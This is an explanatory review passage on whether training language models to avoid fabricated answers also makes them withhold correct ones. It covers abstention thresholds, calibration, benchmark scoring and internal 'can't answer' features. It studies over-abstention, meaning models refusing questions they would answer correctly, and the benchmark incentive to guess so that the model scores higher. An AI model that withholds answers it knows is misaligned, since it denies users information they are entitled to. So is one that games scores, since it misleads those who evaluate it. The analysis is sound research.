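# Does training AI models not to make things up also stop them saying what they know?

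## Right answers, wrong answers and answers withheld

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text to produce similar text. When a user asks a factual question, a model can produce a fluent answer whether or not its training text contained the fact, and some of these answers are false. Developers try to reduce false answers by training models to reply "I don't know", instructing them to answer only when sure, or filtering out doubtful answers before users see them. Each of these methods can also withhold correct answers. A growing body of research examines how many correct answers are lost along with the errors, and whether this loss is avoidable.

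In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Large models seldom get a much-discussed birthday such as Einstein's wrong. Suppose a developer trains such a model until it stops inventing dates for obscure people. Users lose nothing if it still gives Einstein's birthday, but if it now declines birthdays in general, they lose an answer it would have got right nearly every time. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, warn that tuning a model to decline questions about rare facts often makes it evasive about well-known ones too.

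### Terms

A *fabrication* is a false statement that a model presents as fact without grounds. Most papers use the wider word "hallucination" and in practice count every wrong answer as one, including misconceptions copied from the training text. The count can even take in right answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had an annotator recheck 150 responses that a program had graded by matching them against reference answers, and 40 of those marked as errors turned out to be correct. (The sample was not random, so this is not an overall error rate for the grading.)

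A *warranted assertion* is an answer that a model gives plainly when its chance of being right on that question is high enough for the stakes. Whether an answer is warranted depends on that chance, not on whether the answer turns out to be right. If a model guesses a stranger's birthday and happens to get it right, withholding that guess would mean one fewer right answer, but the model would not be withholding anything it knew.

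*Abstention* means declining to answer because of uncertainty. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses the word more broadly to include refusals of harmful requests. The two can look alike in a transcript, but a refusal to explain how to make a poison doesn't depend on whether the model could have explained it correctly. *Over-abstention*, which some papers call over-refusal, means declining questions that the model would have answered correctly often enough to justify answering.

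A *hedge* is a middle course between answering and abstaining, in which the model gives an answer but marks it as uncertain. Wen and colleagues class this as partial abstention. Yona and colleagues propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so an appropriately hedged wrong answer would no longer count as one.

A model's *coverage* is the share of questions in a set that it answers, and its *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, take both measures from older work on classifiers that can decline to answer. They argue for reporting the two separately, because combining them into a single score requires assuming how much an abstention is worth.

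### When answering is worth the risk

The rule for when to answer is older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best possible rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. In its simplest form, the rule needs only two numbers.

Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer lose L points, where L is the *error penalty*. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

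p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better exactly when p(1 + L) is greater than L, that is, when

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The number t is the *threshold*. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns (L = 1), the threshold is 0.5. If it costs three times as much, the threshold is 0.75, and at nine times it is 0.9. With no penalty at all the threshold is 0, and even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday is worth making. Kalai and colleagues start from the other end, choosing t and setting the penalty to t/(1 − t), which is the same relation. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

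Statisticians often write the rule in terms of losses. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, and a system should answer only when the probability of its best answer is above 1 − c. This is equivalent to the version in points. Compared with a right answer, abstaining gives up 1 point and an error gives up 1 + L, so c = 1/(1 + L) and 1 − c = L/(1 + L). According to the same paper, the rule doesn't require a system to know the exact probability. With c = 0.2, the system has to establish only that the probability is above 0.8, and whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't affect the decision.

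The estimated probability still has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. This is normal for language models, because nobody can observe the true chance that a given answer is right.

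### One hundred questions

The rule can lose right answers even when the probabilities are correct. In an invented example, a model faces 100 questions. It has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on 50 of them, a 0.4 chance on 30, and a 0.15 chance on 20. If it answers everything, it can expect 45, 12 and 3 right answers from the three groups, for a total of 60 right and 40 wrong.

With a threshold of 0.2, the model withholds its answers to the 20 weakest questions, which removes 17 errors and 3 right answers. With a threshold of 0.5, it also withholds its answers to the middle group, which raises the totals to 35 errors and 15 right answers removed. The table compares these policies with two others, one that withholds half the answers at random and one that withholds every wrong answer and no right ones. The last column gives the score with an error penalty of 1.

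| Policy | Answered | Right | Wrong | Risk | Score (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% | 20 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 80 | 57 | 23 | 29% | 34 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% | 40 |
| Withhold half at random | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40% | 10 |
| Withhold only wrong answers | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 60 |

Raising the threshold loses more right answers for each error removed. Withholding the weakest group's answers loses 3 right answers and removes 17 errors, or about 0.18 right answers lost per error removed. For the middle group, it loses 12 and removes 18, a ratio of 0.67. For the strong group, it would lose 45 and remove 5, a ratio of 9. In general the ratio is p/(1 − p), where p is the share of a group's answers that are right, and withholding makes sense as long as this ratio is below L, the penalty for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 9, the strong group breaks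 even because its 45 right answers earn 45 points and its 5 wrong ones lose 45.

With the threshold at 0.5, accuracy over all 100 questions falls from 60% to 45%. All 15 lost answers were to questions on which the model was more likely to be wrong than right, so none was a warranted assertion if an error is as bad as a right answer is good. A fall in accuracy therefore overstates the loss of knowledge, and by this standard no knowledge was lost. But for a user who minds an error only a quarter as much as they value a right answer, the proper threshold is 0.2, and 12 of the 15 answers were worth having.

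Random withholding shows the opposite failure. It halves the number of wrong answers, from 40 to 20, so a study that reported only the share of questions answered wrongly would record a large improvement. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the hallucination rate, which falls under random withholding although no decision has improved. Risk stays at 40%. To remove 35 errors by random withholding, the model would have to withhold 87 or 88 of every 100 answers and lose more than 52 right ones, compared with 15 for the threshold. It is more useful to compare the methods at *matched coverage*, where both answer the same share of questions. At 50 answers each, the threshold leaves 5 errors and random withholding leaves 20.

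### Calibration and discrimination

How many right answers are withheld in removing errors depends on the confidence signal, the number used to estimate the chance that an answer is right. It may be a probability computed inside the model, a percentage the model states in words, or a score that a separate *confidence estimator* gives the finished answer. The signal can be good in two ways that are easy to confuse.

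*Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. *Discrimination* is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. Yona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a signal that assigns 0.6 to every answer of a model that is right 60% of the time. This signal is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For the 100 questions above, any threshold below 0.6 would let every answer through, including the 40 errors, and any threshold above 0.6 would withhold them all.

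The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three-level signal in the example is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of about 0.84, but no threshold on it brings risk below 10% unless the model stops answering altogether.

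Terven and colleagues found that confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones well enough to be useful. They had Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), judge its own answers to 2,000 trivia questions. The raw scores were far too confident. The researchers recalibrated them with a formula fitted on separate questions, and the average squared error of the scores (the Brier score) fell from 0.314 to 0.189. The AUROC stayed at 0.779 because the formula kept the scores in the same order. At a threshold of 0.85, the recalibrated scores let through only 2 of the 2,000 answers. A second scorer, which the researchers had trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, reached an AUROC of 0.852. At the same threshold it released answers to 20.9% of the questions, and 11.3% of those answers were wrong. Calibration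 makes a score of 0.85 mean an 85% chance of being right, but the second scorer let more answers through because it ranked them better.

It is harder to establish how many right answers a model would lose at realistic levels of discrimination. Yona and colleagues estimated this by simulating a well-calibrated model that starts with 25% errors and withholds answers until it reaches 5%. If its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, the model must discard 52% of its right answers. At 0.85 it still discards about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or above. In the studies of factual questions that they reviewed, AUROC mostly lay between 0.70 and 0.85. The percentages come from simulated data with one particular spread of confidence, so they are not a forecast for any given product. They do suggest that, with the signals those studies tested, a model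 held to very few errors would have to withhold many right answers.

A model that uses a calibrated signal to decide when to abstain can also withhold answers it knows. In the example, the model gets 12 of the 30 questions with a score of 0.4 right. The example assumed that the model was unsteady on all 30, so that asking again would produce a different 12 correct answers and abstaining would lose only guesses. But the model may instead get the same 12 right and the same 18 wrong every time, with a signal that doesn't separate the two groups. Abstaining would then withhold 12 answers that the model reliably gets right. Calibration, accuracy and coverage are identical in both cases, but asking the model each question many times would show which case applies.

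### A test on the declined questions

Accuracy and coverage are thus both poor guides to whether a model has become too cautious. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter test. Of the questions a model declined, the share it would have answered correctly if made to answer should be below t. A companion test requires that the model be right on more than a share t of the questions it did answer.

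If the model's chance of answering each declined question correctly was below t, the average over all of them must be below t too. In the 100-question example, withholding answers below a threshold of 0.5 passes the test, because the model would have got 15 of the 50 declined questions right, or 30%. Withholding answers at random fails, because the model would have got 30 of the 50 right, or 60%. Running the test takes some extra work, because someone has to get the missing answers, either by forcing the model to respond or by putting the same questions to the version from before the intervention.

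Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test uses an average, and a large number of hopeless questions can hide the loss of good ones. If the model in the example also declined 20 of its 50 strong questions, it would withhold 18 right answers that it should have given. It would have been right on 33 of the 70 questions it declined, or 47%, and would still pass. The test also doesn't catch a signal that is calibrated but blunt, since 12 reliable answers among 30 declined questions come to only 40%.

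Some strong models would still withhold too many right answers. Wu and colleagues asked leading 2025 models to state their confidence in their answers to 100 very hard mathematics problems, and treated every answer with confidence below a threshold as withheld. At fairly low thresholds, several models would have withheld too much, because the share of withheld answers that were right was higher than the threshold. This happens when a model's low confidence ratings are too low. If a model states 10% confidence in a set of answers and 40% of them are right, a 20% threshold will withhold them all.

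### Where the lost answers go

Right answers go missing for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

A high threshold may be deliberate. A service that gives drug doses might treat one error as being as bad as 19 right answers are good, which puts the threshold at 0.95. The model in the example should then withhold every answer, losing 45 right answers to prevent 5 errors. Someone using the same service to settle a bet would find it far too cautious, but it is working as intended. If the threshold is set in a filter outside the model, the operator can lower it.

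Another cause is poor discrimination, meaning that the lost right answers have the same scores as errors. Lowering the threshold does not help much because it brings back both. Yona and colleagues complain that many reported reductions in hallucination only move along an existing trade-off between errors and useful answers, when the real achievement would be to keep more right answers at the same error rate. That requires a signal that better separates right answers from wrong ones, or a model that gets more questions right to begin with.

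The remaining cause is training that raises a model's threshold for answering above the one its developers intended, so that it declines questions they would want it to answer. Two kinds of training matter most. *Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller set of example questions with the desired replies. To teach abstention, researchers typically find the questions the model gets wrong and make "I don't know" the desired reply. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This implies a threshold of 0.5, because answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

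Neither method guarantees that the trained model will switch from answering to abstaining at the threshold its examples or scores imply. In a preliminary experiment, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, with the threshold stated in each question, and it declined too often even when the threshold was 0. At that setting errors carry no penalty, so abstaining can never score better than answering, and the model gained nothing by withholding right answers. Zhang and colleagues retrained a model with several different rewards for abstention and found that its coverage barely changed.

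Fine-tuning can also make models abstain far too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which questions come with retrieved documents, includes two models fine-tuned for abstention with a method called Trust-Align. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The loss of lucky guesses could explain these falls, so the untuned models' accuracy on the declined questions is better evidence. The smaller tuned model declined 395 answerable questions. Its untuned version got 43.2% of those right, not far below its 49.1% on all answerable questions. The larger tuned model declined 401, and its untuned version got 52.4% of those right, compared with 57.9% on all answerable questions. If the tuned models had declined questions at random, the two percentages in each pair would have been about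 equal. On answerable questions, then, whether a tuned model declined depended little on whether the original model had the answer.

This is partly because Trust-Align teaches a model to abstain whenever the documents do not state the answer, while *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from the model's own memory. The tuned models declined more of the questions that had no answer, as intended, but they also say "I don't know" to questions they could have answered from memory.

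## How tests score an answer, an error and an abstention

A developer will notice that a model has become too cautious only if the test score shows it. Tests of factual knowledge sort responses into right, wrong and declined, then combine the three counts into one score. Common scoring methods give abstentions very different values, so they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

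*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, one of two sets of short factual questions that come up repeatedly in this research. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A question was included only if a second annotator gave the same answer as the first without having seen it, and if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. A language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Hedging an answer with "I think" does not change its mark.

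The other set comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. Models answer from memory, without search tools. The company tells them in the prompt to be clear when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail, such as 25 where the reference answer is 24.8, get a fourth mark, partially correct. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy to be informative, according to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The new set has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

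Both sets favour questions that models get wrong, which limits how well they can measure over-abstention. SimpleQA excluded any draft question that all four OpenAI models answered correctly. A model that had started avoiding easy questions, such as the date of Einstein's birthday, would therefore lose very little on either test, although its users would notice at once.

Errors in the reference answers also matter more when a test penalises wrong answers. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of their questions, and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the set is faulty. A model that answered every question correctly but was marked wrong on that 3% would have an accuracy of 97%. With an error penalty of 1 it would score 94 out of 100, and with a penalty of 9 it would score 70. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions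 to remove wrong labels and duplicates and to balance the topics.

### Scores with a fixed penalty

Let c be the share of all questions a model gets right, i the share it gets wrong and n the share it declines, so that c + i + n = 1. (Partially correct answers are left out here for simplicity.)

*Accuracy* is c, the share of questions answered correctly. An abstention scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so answering can raise a model's score but never lower it, even when the model is unlikely to be right. In Chow's rule, this corresponds to an error penalty of 0 and a confidence threshold for answering of 0.

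Many papers report i, wrong answers as a share of all questions, and call it the hallucination rate. This rate treats an abstention the same as a right answer, so a model can never improve its score by answering instead of abstaining, and it gets a perfect score by declining every question.

Subtracting wrong answers from right ones, c − i, scores an abstention halfway between a right answer and a wrong one, as Zhang and colleagues point out. This score has an error penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The main AA-Omniscience score is c − i multiplied by 100. Jackson and colleagues called it the Omniscience Index, and the company now calls it the Net Score. The general form is c − L × i, where L is the error penalty. Wei and colleagues recommend it to testers willing to choose a somewhat arbitrary L, because it has no loophole. At L = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of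 its answers are right, and none of the eight models Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 came near 90%.

A model that declined every question would score 0 on the Omniscience Index, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation, though even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty for a wrong answer to 0.5, which would lower the threshold for answering from a half to a third. But the high rank may not be a fault in the score, because it reflects the fact that 33 models gave more wrong answers than right ones. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, users of those models would have been better off with no answers to questions this hard.

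### Scores whose penalty moves

Under the remaining scores, the value of an abstention depends on how the model does on the other questions or on how an earlier model did.

*Accuracy on attempted questions* is c/(c + i), or 1 minus risk. The formula leaves out abstentions. An extra answer raises the score on average only if its chance of being right is higher than the model's current score. A model that is right on 90% of its answers would score higher on average if it withheld an answer with an 85% chance of being right. It could keep doing this until it answered only the question it was surest of.

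The *F-score* on SimpleQA is an attempt to combine this with accuracy. It is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

F = 2c/(2c + 2i + n).

Wei and colleagues show that a model which is at least 50% sure of an answer always gains by giving it, but the actual threshold is lower. When the F-score is written in counts instead of shares, answering a question rather than declining it adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above half the current F-score. GPT-4o, which scored 38.4% in 2024, would have gained by guessing whenever it had more than a 19% chance of being right. Haas and colleagues kept the F-score for their revised set, where the best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6%, so its threshold was about 28%.

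Two models can have similar F-scores even when one declines far more questions than the other. GPT-4o declined 1% of the SimpleQA questions, and got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35%, and got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. Their F-scores were close, at 38.4% for GPT-4o and 35.0% for Claude. Claude scores much higher if the percentage wrong is subtracted from the percentage right, with −7.2 to GPT-4o's −22.6.

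### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience has its own definition of the hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = i/(i + n),

with partially correct answers added to the denominator. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the likelihood of a wrong answer when the model doesn't know the right one. But the formula has no way of telling what a model knows. If a model declines a question it would have answered correctly, the question goes into the denominator as one it didn't know, and over-abstention looks like honesty.

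The hallucination rate, which is errors divided by errors plus abstentions, favours abstentions over right answers. A model that gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 20/40, or 50%. If its developer makes it decline 20 of the questions it used to get right, the rate falls to 20/60, or 33%, although the model makes as many errors as before. If it instead learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, and gives them, the rate rises to 20/30, or 67%.

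The hallucination rate also doesn't show how far to trust the answers a model gives. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39% and 81%. These figures imply that about 22% of all Haiku's responses were wrong, against 49% of GPT-5's. Leaving aside abstentions and partial answers, about 58% of Haiku's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it declined far more of the questions it couldn't answer, and probably also some that it could.

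Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and the Net Score beside the hallucination rate, which makes the problem easier to spot. The company says its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would get 5 points, all from the second part. A model with GPT-5's figures from 2025 would get slightly less, 4.85 points, with 3.9 from accuracy and 0.95 from the second part.

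### Measuring against the original model

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, wanted one number for whether abstention training has improved a model. Their *Truthful Helpfulness Score* compares the trained model with the one it started from. They define it by the areas of triangles on a graph of right against wrong answers, but it reduces to

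c − i × (c₀/i₀),

where c₀ and i₀ are the shares that the original model got right and wrong. This is the familiar score with a penalty, except that the penalty is the original model's ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The original model scores 0. So does the original model with any fraction of its answers withheld at random, because right and wrong answers then shrink in the same proportion.

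One of their results shows how useful the Truthful Helpfulness Score is. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to abstain on trivia questions it had got wrong, then tested it on Natural Questions, a different question set. Wrong answers fell from 59.7% of all questions to 25.6%, but right answers also fell, from 40.3% to 17.2%. The score was −0.1, although the training would look successful in a paper that reported only errors. Discarding about 57% of the original model's answers at random would have given the same totals without any training.

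The changing penalty makes results harder to compare across studies. For Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, which the original model mostly got wrong, an error cancels out 0.41 of a right answer. For Llama 3 8B on a set of science questions, which the original model mostly got right, an error cancels out 4.1 right answers. This tenfold difference doesn't reflect any difference in how much an error matters to users.

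A score calculated from totals can also miss answers that a model has stopped giving. Zhu and colleagues invented a case in which the original model gets 50 questions right and 50 wrong. After training, one version gets 30 right and 20 wrong and declines 50, while another gets 30 right and 15 wrong and declines 55. The second seems plainly better, and the Truthful Helpfulness Score rates it higher, at 15 against 10. An older honesty score rates the first slightly higher, which Zhu and colleagues count as a defect. But the older score takes account of which questions each version declined. The first declines 10 that the original model got right, and the second declines 15, partly offset by 5 newly learned answers. The second is still the better choice for a user, but a researcher has to compare the versions question by question to find out whether training has stopped the model from saying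 things it knew.

### Two models and eight scores

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the choice of score determines which of two models ranks higher. Model A answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. Model B answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, A therefore gets 4.95% right and 0.05% wrong, while B gets 72% right and 8% wrong.

The table gives both models' results under each score, along with those of a version of B that withholds half its answers at random. The Truthful Helpfulness Score needs an original model, so the table assumes one that answered everything and got 75% right. Answering improves the score only when the chance of being right is above the figure in the second column.

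| Score | Threshold | A | B | B, half withheld at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 4.95% | 72% | 36% |
| F-score | half the current F-score | 9.4% | 80% | 51% |
| Right minus wrong | 0.5 | 4.9 | 64 | 32 |
| Truthful Helpfulness Score | 0.75 (original model's accuracy) | 4.8 | 48 | 24 |
| Right minus 9 × wrong | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | current value | 99% | 90% | 90% |
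| Wrong answers, share of all questions (lower is better) | none: answering never helps | 0.05% | 8% | 4% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate (lower is better) | none: answering never helps | 0.05% | 29% | 6% |

Model B does better on the first four scores and model A on the last four. With a penalty for errors, A overtakes B at about L = 8.4. Model A, which says almost nothing, is therefore the better choice only for someone who regards one error as worse than eight or nine missing answers.

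Withholding answers at random again looks like progress on the last two scores, cutting the AA-Omniscience rate from 29% to 6%. Accuracy on attempted questions stays at 90%, so it doesn't reflect the loss of half the right answers.

None of these scores shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain. As Zhang and colleagues note, B might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Finding out would require comparing the models when they answer the same share of questions.

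### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores help to keep models fabricating answers. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses at birthdays, with a one-in-365 chance of being right each time, scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know. In their account, tests encourage fabrication indirectly, because developers compare models on leaderboards and have a reason to prefer whatever raises the score. They think a few specialised hallucination tests won't change this as long as hundreds of ordinary ones give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They want the main tests to penalise a confident error more than an abstention, and to give partial credit for well-placed expressions of doubt. Some exams for people have long deducted marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing.

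Their example compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. On an accuracy leaderboard, the older model is two points ahead. If the score is instead the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the older model gets −51 and the newer one gets −4.

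Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones than o4-mini, or about 0.04 right answers lost per error avoided. If both models knew the same facts, o4-mini's extra answers were right about 4% of the time, so abstaining lost little of value. But they are different models, and if gpt-5-thinking-mini knows more, it may have withheld many answers it had grounds to give while its extra knowledge kept its total of right answers close to o4-mini's.

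### What a simple check costs

The version of the paper that *Nature* published in 2026 has a cleaner comparison because it tests each model against itself. Kalai and colleagues ran four models from 2025 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a check that abstains when two responses to the same question disagree. An earlier result from Wei and colleagues gives some reason to expect such a check to work. When they asked a model the same question 100 times, the more often its most frequent answer appeared, the more likely that answer was to be right.

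The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so each would have dropped on an ordinary accuracy leaderboard. At a penalty of 1, the score is right answers minus wrong answers, so the fall in wrong answers equals the rise in the score plus the fall in accuracy. The first model's score rose by about 9 points while its accuracy fell by 10, so its wrong answers must have fallen by about 19 points.

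| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with check | Right answers lost per 100 questions | Errors removed per 100 questions | Right answers lost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71% | 61% | 10 | about 19 | 0.53 |
| Second | 49% | 42% | 7 | about 30 | 0.23 |
| Third | 49% | 36% | 13 | about 32 | 0.41 |
| Fourth | 37% | 34% | 3 | about 10 | 0.30 |

Withholding answers at random would have lost many more right answers for each error removed. The first model was right on 71% of the questions and wrong on at most 29%, so it would have lost at least 2.4 right answers per error removed. The second and third models would have lost at least 0.96, and the fourth at least 0.59.

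The way the check works explains why all four ratios are below 1. Suppose a model always answers, gives its two responses independently, and shows the user the first one only if they agree. A right answer followed by a wrong one is as likely as a wrong answer followed by a right one. The check withholds the first response in both cases, so on average these cases remove one error for each right answer lost. When the two responses are different wrong answers, the check removes further errors without losing any right answers. It misses only the errors that the model repeats.

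The right answers lost in this way include lucky guesses. On 100 questions where a model has a 0.3 chance of being right, it would give 30 right answers, and the check would withhold about 21 of them. Few people would want those answers presented as fact. But on 100 questions where its chance is 0.9, the check would still withhold about 9 of the 90 right answers because the second response happened to be wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, those 9 are warranted assertions. The four accuracy figures don't show how the lost answers divide between the two kinds, and finding out would take many more than two responses to each question. The ratios in the table therefore give only an upper limit on the loss of knowledge.

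### Open rubrics

Penalising errors makes scores harder to interpret if the model doesn't know the size of the penalty. A model with a 0.7 chance of being right should answer if an error loses 1 point and abstain if it loses 3. Models are told in the AA-Omniscience prompt that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not by how much. A model that took this to mean it should be 90% sure would withhold answers with a 0.5 to 0.9 chance of being right, and its Net Score would be lower on average than if it had given them. A low score could then reflect either the model's poor judgement of what it knows or a wrong guess about the penalty.

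Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, in which each question includes the penalty for a wrong answer. A model can then work out how confident it should be before answering, and testers can ask the same question with different penalties to see whether it abstains more as the penalty rises.

When they scored the models this way, the check that had lowered accuracy improved scores at every penalty. The table above suggests why. The check raises the score when L is greater than the number of right answers lost per error removed, which is only 0.53 even for the first model. The advantage grows with the penalty. For the first model, it would be about 9 points per 100 questions at a penalty of 1 and about 47 at a penalty of 3. These figures assume that the models answer as they did before. If a model abstained more in response to the stated penalty, the check would have fewer errors to remove.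 Accuracy is the same score with a penalty of 0, and a check that only withholds answers can never raise it.

An open rubric lets a model choose the right threshold for answering, but the model still has to act on it. The small model in Wu and colleagues' preliminary experiment failed to do so.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot for a drug dose or a footballer's birthday doesn't add how much a wrong answer would matter. The developer therefore has to choose a default, or the model has to infer the stakes from the question. A good score on a test that states its penalties is not evidence that either will do this well.

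## What inside a model decides whether it answers

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer helps only if the model can use what it knows when deciding whether to answer. Researchers study that decision by reading and altering the numbers inside a model while it runs. They have found signals for whether a name is familiar, how much doubt the model will express, and whether it will answer. These signals overlap, but the evidence suggests that no single switch controls them all.

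Whether the same signal registers that a fact is missing and makes the model abstain affects how many right answers a developer has to give up. If one signal did both, strengthening abstention would mean strengthening that signal, and the loss of right answers would depend on how well it distinguished known facts from unknown ones. If the signals are separate, a developer may be able to lose fewer right answers, because the model may hold information about its own knowledge that doesn't affect whether it answers. A developer could also lose more, by making the model more reluctant to answer regardless of what it knows.

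### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every *token*, or piece of text. The list has 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A *direction* is a fixed pattern across the list, and a *feature* is a direction that becomes active when the text contains something recognisable, such as the name of a film. Researchers *steer* a model by adding a multiple of a direction to the list as the model runs, and then see how its replies change.

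In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features inside a model that separate known names from unknown ones. They asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. In the 2-billion-parameter version, one feature was active on real titles such as *12 Angry Men*, and another on invented ones such as *20 Angry Men*.

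Steering with the unknown-name feature made the chat version decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, but the main results don't give a refusal rate for known names. Steering with the known-name feature made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

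The unknown-name feature also affected recall. Parts of the model called attention heads carry facts about a name to the place where the answer will begin. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, those heads took less information from the name, even when the model knew it. Training that relied on this feature could therefore make the model less able to retrieve facts, as well as less likely to state them.

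### Abstaining by default

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. Their method shows which features raise or lower the activity of others when the model responds to a particular question.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. Any question from a user activates features that switch this group on, so it is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball".

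The model can make up an answer when a familiar name suppresses its "can't answer" features even though it lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

The mechanism also suggests how a model could stop giving right answers. The model may have learned a fact about someone whose name is too unfamiliar to suppress the "can't answer" features. If further training strengthened those features, answers like this would probably be among the first the model stopped giving.

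The experiments on the Jordan question gave mixed results. Suppressing the known-answer features sometimes made the model reply with a word such as "Hypothetical", but activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline. The researchers often had to push features far beyond their usual values to get an effect. They tested individual questions and did not measure what share of known questions the steered model would decline.

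### What a feature can force and what it normally does

A feature can force a behaviour without being what normally produces it. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether this was true of the features Ferrando and colleagues had found. Strong steering with the unknown-name feature again raised abstention, from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names. They then changed the feature at a single token, on 400 new questions. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, while an abnormally high value raised it by 12 points.

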